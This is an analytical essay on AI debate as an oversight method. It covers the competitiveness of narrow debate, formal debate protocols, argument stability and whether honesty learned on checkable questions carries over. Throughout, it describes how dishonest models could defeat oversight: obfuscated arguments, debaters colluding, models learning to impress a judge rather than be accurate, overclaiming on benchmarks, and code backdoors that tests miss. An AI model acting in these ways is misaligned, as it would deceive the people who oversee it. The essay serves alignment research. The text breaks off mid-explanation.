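One safety goal is to bring out a model's knowledge, so that a supervisor can see any harm in a plan that the model can detect. But the knowledge that debate can't bring out may also be worth money to a company.

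Suppose a model advises on whether to buy a supplier. Some of its reasons are in the supplier's contracts, and debaters could argue over those clause by clause. Others come from patterns in thousands of earlier takeovers, which give the model a sense that the managers are about to leave. If debate can bring out only the first kind of reason, the buyer has to decide without the second. A rival that simply follows its model's advice gets the benefit of both. (It also has no way of knowing whether the advice is honest.)

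It is hard to say how common such cases are. Barnes and Christiano gave no figure for the "many important decisions" they thought debate would miss. Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that nearly all tasks are at least partly fuzzy. They count writing quality, matters of taste and open-ended research as entirely fuzzy. Even coding is partly fuzzy, because although a program can run the tests, people also want code that others can maintain.

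This supports the first premise less than it seems to. Debate may still work on fuzzy tasks, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope to use it on them. Their observation shows that a developer can't achieve much by sticking to tasks with an answer key, but not that debaters would be unable to find the flaws in a bad research plan.

The second premise is easier to defend, because the designers of narrow methods largely accept it. The 2025 post *Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that the protocol it announces needs stable arguments to be useful. Hubinger discusses a similar limit in another method, which trains an agent for one domain and teaches it to halt when a situation is too unlike its training. He thought this would reduce the developer's reliance on shaky generalisation but would produce only narrow systems. Whether those could compete would depend on whether general systems proved feasible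 and economically necessary. Companies now sell general-purpose models, so at least their feasibility is no longer in doubt.

In May 2020, Hubinger was more hopeful about debate itself. The NEXP result suggested that debate could in the limit settle almost any interesting question, and he took this as a strong theoretical argument that debate would be competitive. He warned that the result might mean little in practice, because no real model is arbitrarily strong. Seven months later, the obfuscated arguments problem showed that this warning was important. Narrow debate avoids the problem by giving up the breadth that had made debate look competitive.

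### Tools and agents

The third premise goes back to a dispute about whether AI should act or only advise. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, while the driver decides whether to take it. Such a "tool" might be extremely useful and much safer than an "agent" that carries out its own plans.

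Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs would lose to agents. He argued that people want to be at their destination, not just to have good directions. He also argued that an agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can choose to only give advice, and that it does better where acting helps. He allowed that regulation or the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expected the pressure to adopt them to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense.

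This argument applies quite directly to narrow debate. A restricted system can't answer questions outside its range, while an unrestricted system can answer them or decline whenever that is best. A rival could copy the restricted system and add the missing answers.

This argument holds only if adding answers to uncheckable questions does not make the rest of the system worse. To train a system on those questions, the rival needs some source of reward, and if that source is a judge who can be fooled, the system may learn to persuade. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that such habits could spread, so that a model that learns to get around its instructions in one setting becomes more willing to do so in general. In that case, the unrestricted system would lack some of the restricted system's strengths. But the rival would lose business only if its customers noticed the difference.

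Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run. This argument is much weaker against narrow debate, because the research system in the safety case sketch is already an agent and keeps most of these advantages despite the limits on its questions and surroundings.

### Lost scope, added computing and delay

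A restricted developer can fall behind in more than one way. Hubinger asks whether a team with a reasonable lead could complete the training without losing that lead, and separately whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates performance, cost and date, so a system can be cheap and capable but too late. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he was at OpenAI, similarly separates taxes on performance, development and time to deployment. Narrow debate could set a developer back in all three ways, by limiting what its system can do, requiring more computing and delaying deployment.

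Leike measures lost performance by the extra computing it would take to make up for it. If an aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model, the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, but that includes the answer the model would have written anyway.)

Lost scope can't be measured on this scale, because no amount of computing gets a customer an answer that the system declines to give. In an Alignment Forum entry on the alignment tax, markovial and Dakara describe a worst case they call "Max Tax", in which aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so people have to choose between an unaligned system and no benefit at all. A restricted system gives its users that choice on every question it declines, even if it loses no performance on the rest. Averaging over all questions hides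 this loss. A company might accept paying 10% more for every answer, but not losing the 10% of answers that decide whether it can launch its product.

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. As Leike says, this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways too.

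Debate uses extra compute mainly during training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, like Irving and colleagues in 2018, leave the debate out of the deployed system, so answering a customer's question need not take more compute than it would with any other model. The safety case sketch requires more compute because it relies on online training, so the developer has to keep running debates as long as the system is in use.

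Delay may well be the largest of the three disadvantages. Leike reports that turning GPT-3 into an aligned product took OpenAI about nine months, and that by 2022 the company could do the same work in about three months by reusing code and data. He adds that this trend can't simply continue, because more capable models will need different techniques. A developer who waited for the missing exploration guarantee might never deploy at all, rather than deploy a few months late.

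The kind of contest determines which disadvantage of a restricted system matters most. In one scenario Kokotajlo imagines, a single system improves so fast that its owners gain control of the future. A project that takes 100 days longer then loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In a second scenario, AI agents gradually take over the economy over several decades, and price and performance decide which designs spread. In a third, powerful factions compete for years through strategy and coalition-building, and the side with the best AI advisers wins. Delay would hurt narrow debate most in the first scenario. Its limited scope would probably hurt it most in the third, because leaders want advice on the questions of judgement that debaters find hard to settle.

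### A job with ten steps

Most valuable work takes more than one answer, so a system restricted to checkable questions may have to decline part of many jobs even if most individual steps are in scope. Suppose a job has ten steps, each with an independent 0.9 probability of being in scope. The probability that all ten are in scope is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the system would have to decline at least one step in about two thirds of such jobs.

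If each step of a ten-step job has a 95% chance of being in scope, about 60% of jobs are wholly in scope. Reaching 90% of jobs requires 99% per step. For hundred-step jobs, 99% per step leaves only about 37% wholly in scope. So as rivals sell systems that take on longer jobs, a restricted system could fall further behind without getting any worse at the individual steps.

The result is very sensitive to the assumption of independence, though. Suppose nine steps out of ten are still in scope. If the out-of-scope steps fill one job in ten and appear in no others, 90% of jobs are wholly in scope, but if every job contains exactly one out-of-scope step, none are.

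Real work probably has some of each pattern. The share of steps that are out of scope will range from small in jobs that are mostly proving theorems to large in jobs that are mostly choosing research directions. But a lot of jobs start with judging what is worth doing and end with judging whether the result is good enough. If debate can't check those judgements, the out-of-scope steps will be spread across nearly every job, and the 35% will be too optimistic.

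### Handing the step to a person

When a restricted system can't do one step of a job, a person can do that step instead. How far this puts the system behind an unrestricted one depends largely on how much faster AI is than people. Suppose a job has ten steps, each step takes a person a day, and an AI system is a hundred times faster. An unrestricted system finishes the job in a tenth of a day. A restricted system that hands over one step on average needs about 1.09 days, nearly all of it spent on the person's step. The restricted system is still about nine times faster than a person working alone, but the unrestricted system is about eleven times faster than the restricted one.

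Branwen makes the same point with Amdahl's law, a computing rule about how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make those decisions more than twice as fast. He also describes "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, but later the players mainly picked among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

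Hubinger describes a more favourable case, in which people want AI for a small number of high-quality decisions, such as those of a chief executive or an AI researcher. Keeping a person involved is then fairly cheap, and some customers may even pay extra for a person to make the decision, because other people find it easier to negotiate with one. The research agent in the safety case sketch is somewhere in between. People can easily make judgements before and after one of its 12-hour runs, but if a judgement comes up in the third hour, the agent has to stop and wait or carry on without settling it.

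Branwen's examples of trading and chess also apply less well here because their results can be measured. A firm can see that its algorithm makes more money without the overseer, and a chess team can see that it loses when the person interferes. On a question that nobody can check, a company has no such evidence that the machine has become better than the person, so it has less reason to remove the person. It might still do so to save time, and if that was a mistake, it would be slow to find out.

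### Training on less than the system answers

The argument so far depends on the deployed system refusing tasks that debate didn't cover in training. A developer could instead let the system answer everything and train it on the other tasks in the usual way. Customers would then see no refusals, and the only drawbacks for the developer would be extra computing and delay.

This is a good reply to the competition argument, but it gives up much of what made narrow debate attractive, because safety on the unchecked questions would depend on honesty carrying over from the checked ones. If honesty did carry over, customers would lose nothing from the restriction. Otherwise, the developer would have an ordinary unrestricted system with honest answers in some areas, and users might trust it more than they should in the others.

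As a compromise, a system could answer every question but mark the answers that debate supports. Customers could then decide how much to rely on the unmarked ones. Some buyers might even value the marked answers more than a rival's, because the rival's system doesn't make this distinction. But marking answers would do little to prevent sabotage by an agent, which acts on its own conclusions whether or not they are marked.

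### What rivals also have to pay

An alignment tax puts a developer at a disadvantage only if competitors avoid it. Competitors all pay for human feedback, testing and safeguards, and their systems all refuse some requests. Leike's rough guess is that aligning the first InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Customers thought the result was worth it. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

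In that case alignment made the product better, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* considers whether this could hold more widely. A little evidence suggests it could for debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI developers to rely increasingly on language models as judges in training, because people are too slow to assess very long attempts at a task. In their experiments on mathematics, a model trained directly against such a judge kept earning more reward while its accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. Debate training reached a higher peak accuracy and stayed there. If the same happens elsewhere, rivals who skip debate will also lose performance, because their systems will have learned to impress the judge without being more accurate.

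But a system loses customers over a bad answer only if they find out that it is bad. Hubinger notes that a system trained to win approval may offer ideas that sound convincing and don't work. The system's weakness is obvious if those ideas fail quickly, but if they take a long time to fail, it may at first look much more competitive than it is. Uncheckable questions are likely to have many convincing wrong answers that take a long time to fail. A restricted system that declines to say which research programme will produce results in ten years may therefore lose customers to one that confidently gives the wrong answer, and its greater accuracy won't help it until much later, if at all.

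This seems to be the hardest part of the competition argument to answer. It works even if the unrestricted system is bad at the questions in dispute, as long as buyers can't tell.

### Systems that don't have to win customers

Another reply to the fifth premise is that a restricted system could help protect the world without winning a market, if its developer used it to find better ways of aligning the systems that do. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax* attributes to Christiano a distinction between finding ways to pay the tax, for example by coordinating so that everyone pays it, and trying to reduce it. Using a restricted system for alignment research would be an attempt to reduce it.

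Leike argues that performance taxes matter much less for alignment research, because researchers can share their results and don't have to compete for customers. Suppose the alignment work for a new model would take 1% as much computing as developing the model. With a tax of 1,000%, it would take 11%, which a company could probably still afford. He thinks even a hundredfold tax might be acceptable if researchers needed to find a lasting solution only once.

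Hubinger's comments on another restricted design, which he calls STEM AI, show why the choice of domain matters. STEM AI would work only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, without reasoning about people. It might be enormously profitable and cure major diseases, but it couldn't help align other systems with people, so it could speed up the development of dangerous AI without making any of it safer. Buhl and colleagues chose AI research as their domain, which avoids this drawback as long as debate can handle enough of the alignment work.

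Leike's exemption covers only alignment research, but a company that uses AI for that research will also want to use it to make its next model more capable, where it competes directly with other companies. His calculation also concerns computing, which companies can buy, but extra computing doesn't help with a question the system has to decline. Leike himself thinks delay still matters in alignment work. If that work can't keep up with AI capabilities, people would have to slow or pause AI development, which he considers a very difficult coordination problem.

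## How many questions have arguments that debate can check

How often a restricted system has to decline to answer depends on how many questions have arguments that debaters can check. Nobody has counted these questions. Theorists have instead tried to define a checkable argument, and the definition has changed with each new protocol since 2023.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, gives up the zooming-in that lets obfuscated arguments arise. It treats a task as a computation made of many small steps, some of which call for human judgement. Alice and Bob can predict those judgements from what they learned in training. The judge can ask a real person but should do so rarely. A debate has three moves:

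1. Alice writes out the whole computation, with a prediction wherever a step calls for human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, putting at most one question to a person. Alice wins if the step holds, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan for a model to combine the existing studies. The model should search the literature, throw out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement, so the model has to guess what an expert would say about each study.

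Suppose the search finds 400 studies. Checking the guesses directly would take at least 400 expert judgements to give feedback on one training example. In the debate, Bob names one study, perhaps one that Alice kept although half its students dropped out, and an expert checks only that study.

Bob can carry out every step himself, so he can find a wrong step by running the same computation and stopping at the first place where his version differs from Alice's. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater's work is on the order of T log T. For a million steps the logarithm is about 20, so an honest debater does roughly twenty times the work of performing the task, give or take a constant factor. The number of questions to people is the same for a million steps as for a thousand. Both bounds hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

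The protocol can also handle questions on which experts disagree. Alice can predict how likely an expert is to say yes, and the judge tests a disputed prediction by asking the question several times. In another version, the researcher supplies only the question about caffeine. Alice then has to write the plan and justify each part of it, and Bob may attack the plan or any of the justifications.

The judge's reading time is not much of an obstacle either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit can compute the answer, the judge needs to read only three bits more than the base-2 logarithm of the circuit's size, or about 23 bits for a circuit of a million logic gates. But the proof assumes all-powerful debaters, who can always point the judge to the right place. For realistic debaters, the difficulty is finding that place.

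### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate is practical only if Alice can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason to think such an argument at least exists. According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, a simple standard computer can run any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and whatever the model does are both computations, so an argument in steps a person could judge should be at most polynomially longer than the model's computation.

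An argument that is only polynomially longer than the model's computation can still be impractically long. If its length grew with the cube of the number of steps the model takes, a thousand steps for the model would become a billion for a person. The post suggests that a full argument could be about as long as the data a model trained on. For example, a model might have learned from millions of papers that a certain pattern in a table usually means a mislabelled column. The model recognises the pattern in one step, but a justification that a person could check might have to go through those papers.

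Recursion is the obvious remedy. The post adds a second source of answers, a "debater oracle", which represents the model's learned heuristics. It can answer every question a person can and more, but it can also return "don't know". Alice writes a short version of her argument, whose steps rely on these heuristics. Bob picks a step, Alice expands it into steps that a person could judge, and Bob picks one of those. If the short version has 1,000 steps and each would expand into another 1,000, the debaters write out 2,000 steps instead of a million.

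Recursion works only if Bob can tell which step to pick. Alice can obfuscate by relying on steps where neither debater's heuristics give an answer, as in the argument about the factors of RSA-2048. Bob would then have to expand all thousand steps to be sure of finding the false one, so recursion saves no work.

The post explores one way out, in which Bob tests whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the factoring case, he multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy claims to know and is wrong, Alice has failed the test. But Bob can't always write a test question whose answer he knows. For some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, making a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. A commenter objected that the copy could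 admit that it doesn't know. The reply was that this admission would count against Alice only if Bob's question and the original were about equally hard, a condition that nobody knew how to state usefully.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice earns her reward by showing that his estimates are wrong.

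Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the paper in July 2026. In the corrected version, Alice starts by answering yes or no, and Bob states how probable he thinks a "yes" is. Alice gets a small reward to the extent that his estimate agrees with her. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's current probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
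2. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. These probabilities imply a new figure for the claim itself. If it differs from Bob's old figure, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
4. Alice chooses which subclaim to debate next.

Suppose Bob gave the claim a 30% chance, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%. If Alice said 30% was too low, she gains 0.5 times the weight of that round, and Bob loses the same amount. In the last round, a human verdict replaces Bob's new figure.

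Later rounds carry more weight, and the weights depend on a reward ratio r. The corrected paper sets r to 1/ρ, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument may be to errors in its subclaims. With ρ = 4, each round is worth four times as much as the one before.

To see why lying doesn't help, suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. His estimates still imply that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing at this step. She then has to pick a subclaim to dispute. It is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error there will be about one point. Bob can win without finding the flaw because Alice can't find it either. This is the soundness half of the result,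 and it holds for any argument Alice might make, stable or not.

Prover-estimator debate assumes that Alice has no private knowledge. In the discussion under the announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving explained that Bob has to know what Alice knows, for instance because he is a similar model that can see her reasoning. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't counter. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) think in *How to Avoid Debate* that the assumption of equally able debaters may be unrealistic. That assumption is easier to justify when both debaters are copies of one model, as in the safety case sketch, but using copies also makes collusion easier.

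The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It gives a procedure for constructing him, but nobody could run it because it requires the true answers. Training would have to find him another way, and *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports experiments in which training produced degenerate strategies instead. Bob's work also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten, so Alice can offer only a few at a time.

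### Why the truth needs a stable argument

The other half of the result, completeness, is that an honest Alice can win. Bob may lie about the probabilities for a while, but eventually he has to tell the truth or face a human verdict. Later rounds count for more, so Alice then gains more than she has lost.

Suppose, though, that a true claim rests on 100 steps that must all hold. Bob falsely gives the claim a 37% chance. When Alice lists the steps, he gives each of them 99%, which is consistent because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 37%. His figure for the claim is off by 63 percentage points, but his figure for each step is off by only one, so Alice gains very little by disputing any one step. Completeness therefore needs stability, because without it Bob can spread a large lie over so many subclaims that none is worth challenging.

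An unstable argument greatly magnifies small errors. In the same proof, if the judge's confidence in each step drops from 99% to 98%, confidence in the whole proof falls from 37% to 13%. By contrast, if a claim holds whenever most of 15 independent pieces of evidence hold, it is 99.997% likely to be true with 90% confidence in each piece, and 99.993% likely with 89%. This conclusion is much firmer despite the weaker evidence, because eight pieces would have to fail before it did.

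This calculation depends on the word "independent". If all 15 pieces are studies that used the same faulty questionnaire, they could all fail together. The corrected paper defines stability without assuming independence. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε,

however the errors are correlated.

For 15 pieces of evidence that are all in fact sound, ρ is 15/8, or about 1.9. So if each piece has a 10% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 19% chance of being wrong. At 11%, this limit rises to 21%. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100, so the conclusion can be certain to be wrong even if each step has only a 1% chance of error. This happens if exactly one step is false and it is equally likely to be any of them, as in an obfuscated argument.

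The flaw that Irving mentioned in March 2026 was also in this definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that an earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and are now co-authors. The safety case sketch therefore has a better theoretical basis than at the start of 2026, at least for questions with stable arguments.

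Adding evidence might make a fragile argument stable. The 2025 announcement described a way to do this, based on John von Neumann's idea of correcting errors by majority vote. Suppose that three independent checks, each 99% reliable, support each step of the 100-step proof, and a step counts as sound if it passes at least two of them. Confidence in the proof then rises from 37% to 97%. If each check is 98% reliable, confidence rises from 13% to 89%.

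This is a big improvement only if the checks are independent, and the post leaves open whether a human judge could tell. It also doesn't seem to be enough under the corrected definition. However much evidence supports each step, the claim that all hundred hold still depends on every one of them, so its ρ is still 100. To lower ρ, Alice would need a different argument for the same conclusion that still holds if a few steps fail.

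### A few unstable questions can spoil the training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol is safe to use even for someone who isn't confident that the arguments are stable. This is true of soundness, which limits the reward Alice can get by lying. But training also has to reward honesty more than lying, and their theorem guarantees this only when nearly all the questions in training have stable arguments.

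The theorem guarantees an error rate below 5ε at equilibrium. It requires that at most ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions lack a stable argument, where d is the number of rounds. The same limit applies to questions whose subclaims Alice can't answer. With ρ = 4, three rounds and ε = 1%, the limit is one question in 25,600. The limit is this strict because an honest Alice earns only 1/256 on a stable question and could lose far more on an unstable one, so a few unstable questions can cancel out the advantage of honesty on all the others.

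The condition is sufficient, and training might work without it. But a developer who relied on the theorem would have to remove the unstable questions before training, with almost no mistakes, and no one has a test for recognising them.

### Measuring sensitivity directly

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) largely removes this problem with a protocol that keeps the same class of arguments but drops Bob's probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her list. If it is more sensitive than the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those the conclusion depends on most, and the debate moves to that subclaim. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim reached.

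Their example is an AI agent whose statistical method is justified if most of the sound papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of 99 papers do. If her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counted as support must be wrong or fail to support the method. Bob then has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a bad paper by picking one of them at random, so ρ is 4. If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the method, a single bad paper would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50, so ρ is 50 and the argument is too sensitive.

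Over three rounds with ρ = 4, Bob catches a false answer in at least one of every 64 debates on average. Running the debate 300 times would catch it with about 99% probability and would take 300 human judgements. Checking the whole tree, in which each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, would take 970,299 judgements.

Bob needs to understand the structure of the argument well enough to see where errors would matter, but he doesn't have to know which paper is bad. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does, which should make training easier. The guarantee also covers each question separately, while prover-estimator debate gives only an average over many questions. A few unstable questions therefore no longer undermine the guarantee for the stable ones. On the unstable questions, however, Alice loses whether her answer is true or false, so training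 gives her no reason to prefer the truth.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. If every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ queries to human judgement to reliably decide whether the conclusion is right. When all the subclaims must hold, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so they must look at roughly the whole tree.

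This answers Brown-Cohen and colleagues' open question of whether stability is necessary or just an artefact of their protocol. Stability is necessary for protocols that can use human judgement only by asking for it. Chen and colleagues reached a similar condition by replacing debate with a single AI system that proves its answer to a verifier. One of their two methods works only if the answer stays the same when a small share of the human judgements are wrong. The other requires the source of judgements to have a simple algebraic form, which is more plausible for a database than for a person. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation, because the verifier must check every judgement when the answer depends on all of them.

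Given these results, checkability is a matter of degree. A claim that depends on three conditions, all of which must hold, has a ρ of 3, and debaters can manage that at several levels. With a hundred conditions at each of three levels, they would need about a million debates. Somewhere in between, checking an argument takes more computing and human time than the developer will commit. "Checkable" in the safety case sketch therefore has to mean checkable with a stated amount of both.

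The lower bound leaves a gap because it counts Bob's queries along with the judge's and doesn't account for what Bob already knows. Li and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. The alternative would be to stop treating human judgement as a black box, but that would require something like the source code of a person's judgement, which they think is implausible.

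### Barnes's objection

A protocol that used what the debaters already know is close to what Barnes had wanted from the beginning. In June 2025, she commented on the announcement of prover-estimator debate that the technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading".

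Pfau asked her why. He suggested she might have known all along that obfuscation threatened only completeness. If so, he said, the paper should still be news to most people. She replied that she had always thought of it this way, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had asked for something harder, a way to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones that look just like them. She thinks the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in their post.

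Their RSA-2048 example illustrates her point. The honest proof that the number is composite and the dishonest argument that it has no factors both fail if any step is wrong. A protocol that rejects unstable arguments would reject the dishonest one, but it would also reject the honest one as it stands.

Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that the debaters could find an error in the proof much more easily than they could find the factors. Barnes thinks a better protocol could use this difference. A protocol that could detect it could accept some long, fragile arguments, because the debaters would have noticed a flaw if there were one.

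The authors mostly agreed with her. The announcement says the paper offers one route to stability and does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving added that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and he hoped for more debates with humans and for datasets designed to provoke the problem. The corrected paper keeps the title Barnes objected to, though its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

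Barnes also considered the more hopeful possibility that obfuscation is rare. She said her recipe for building obfuscated arguments might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. She also thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could have looked harder for independent lines of evidence. The physics debates are therefore ambiguous evidence about how many questions have stable arguments. Capable people arguing honestly ended up with fragile arguments of about thirty steps, but sturdier arguments may have been available.

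Both sides can be right. The safety case sketch mainly requires soundness, and the protocols of 2025 and 2026 are progress on that. The worry about competition is about completeness. The new theorems precisely describe the limit on what debate can check, but they don't show how much useful work falls within it.

### The questions that seem to be lost

Long arguments in which every step must hold are the clearest example of what debate can't check. Mathematics may be an exception, because a computer can check a formal proof of any length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest. They hope that most questions will be either mathematical, where the conclusion depends precisely on each step, or empirical, where plenty of evidence overlaps.

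Some important questions are neither. "This code contains no backdoor" is true only if every part of the code is clean, and nobody can yet state most of what people mean by "backdoor" as a theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect Alice to defend a large software change by providing many tests, so that the case for the change survives doubts about any one test. Overlapping tests are good evidence against ordinary bugs but poor evidence against a backdoor triggered by one particular input, because every test will miss it for the same reason. This weakness matters for the safety case sketch, where the main fear is sabotage.

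Close calls are also hard to check. Debate can confirm with little effort that most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do, but not when only 50 out of 99 do. People probably want help most often when the evidence is nearly balanced. The loss may still be smaller than it looks, since an honest answer would often be that the evidence is nearly balanced, which a debater could defend with a more stable argument.

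Research taste is harder to assess. Pfau proposed a test in which two debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses some other theorem. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different, valid proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau admitted that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like here. Choosing the next experiment has the same difficulty, because three reasons for preferring an experiment may all come from the same hunch about how models learn and so count as one piece of evidence.

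The last of these losses is expertise learned from patterns. A common example is a model that translates between two languages after seeing only separate texts in each. The evidence for its choice of a word may be spread across all its training text, with no short argument for it. But a commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suspected that a false translation would contradict itself fairly quickly. If so, an opponent could expose it without the full evidence.

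No published study appears to have measured what share of real work falls into these groups. Measuring it would be difficult because sensitivity is a property of individual arguments, while a company needs to know which questions debate can check. A question is out of reach only if every argument for its answer is too fragile, and failing to find a robust argument doesn't prove that none exists. Researchers could start with a few hundred decisions from actual research projects, have experts write the most robust argument they can for each, and calculate how many subclaims would have to fail before the conclusion did. This would put a lower limit on the share that debate can check.

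In AI research, the share of questions that debate can check probably varies a lot with the stage of the work. There is often overlapping evidence about whether a finished set of experiments supports its conclusion, such as repeated runs, several datasets and different ways of measuring the same thing. There usually isn't overlapping evidence about whether the experiments were worth doing. If this is right, debate can check much of what the research agent in the safety case sketch reports, but not much of the judgement about what it should work on.

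## Whether honesty learned on checkable questions carries over

If debate training on checkable questions made a model honest on all questions, its developer could let it answer all of them and avoid most of the competitive disadvantage of restricting it to checkable ones. Debate would only have to cover enough questions to teach the model to be honest.

Jacob Pfau expressed a version of this hope in a 2025 reply to Barnes under *Prover-Estimator Debate*. He wrote that experience with current models already gives strong reason to expect that they will "generalise usably from verifiable domains to looser questions", such as which experiment to run next to test a debate protocol. On this view, the practical value of debate depends on how many resources it takes to make that generalisation more reliable.

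Pfau later co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which is more cautious. According to the paper, models do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, probably because they learned from human feedback or from AI criticism on similar tasks, rather than from practice on mathematics and code. Human feedback works for writing because people can judge it well enough to reward it directly. The same explanation doesn't extend to tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

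"Usably" also leaves open whether the answers are honest. A model could get better at proposing experiments and still exaggerate what they found. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real scientific requests, found overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 had almost the same overall score, but Luna overclaimed in 9.7% of assessments and Opus in 32.6%. The benchmark can't show which training choices made the difference, but it suggests that competence at loose scientific work can carry over without much honesty.

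### Two lessons from the same training

A model that has won thousands of debates on checkable questions may have learned to say what it believes, or to say what a judge would accept after a debate. If the protocol works, both policies give the same answers on checkable questions, so the reward can't favour one over the other.

The two policies differ when the model knows something it can't argue for. In the supplier example, a model with the first policy would tell the buyer that it senses the managers are about to leave. A model with the second would report only what follows from the contracts, because only that kind of reason won debates in training.

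In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a post based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, Barnes described how a model trained on questions people can answer might keep giving human-like answers even when it has learned enough to give better ones. Developers can add training questions where people recognise a good answer, questions where debate helps them recognise a good explanation, and questions that an experiment can settle. Barnes thought these questions together were still unlikely to cover everything a model learns from raw data.

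She still had that reservation in her 2025 comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She thought even the better protocol she hoped for might miss things that models have learned but can't support with any argument a person could understand.

### Letting people do the generalising

In imitative generalisation, the remedy Barnes explains in her post, people rather than the model decide how to generalise from familiar questions to new ones. Her example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky is standing on snow, and a new, unlabelled set that includes huskies on grass. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", since this fits the labelled photographs perfectly. People would find that rule silly, but they can't label the new photographs because they don't know the breeds.

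The method looks for a set of instructions, z, that people find plausible and that also explains the labels:

z* = the z that maximises log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

Here P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing any data, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is how likely the person thinks label yᵢ is for photograph xᵢ, given those instructions. The procedure goes as follows:

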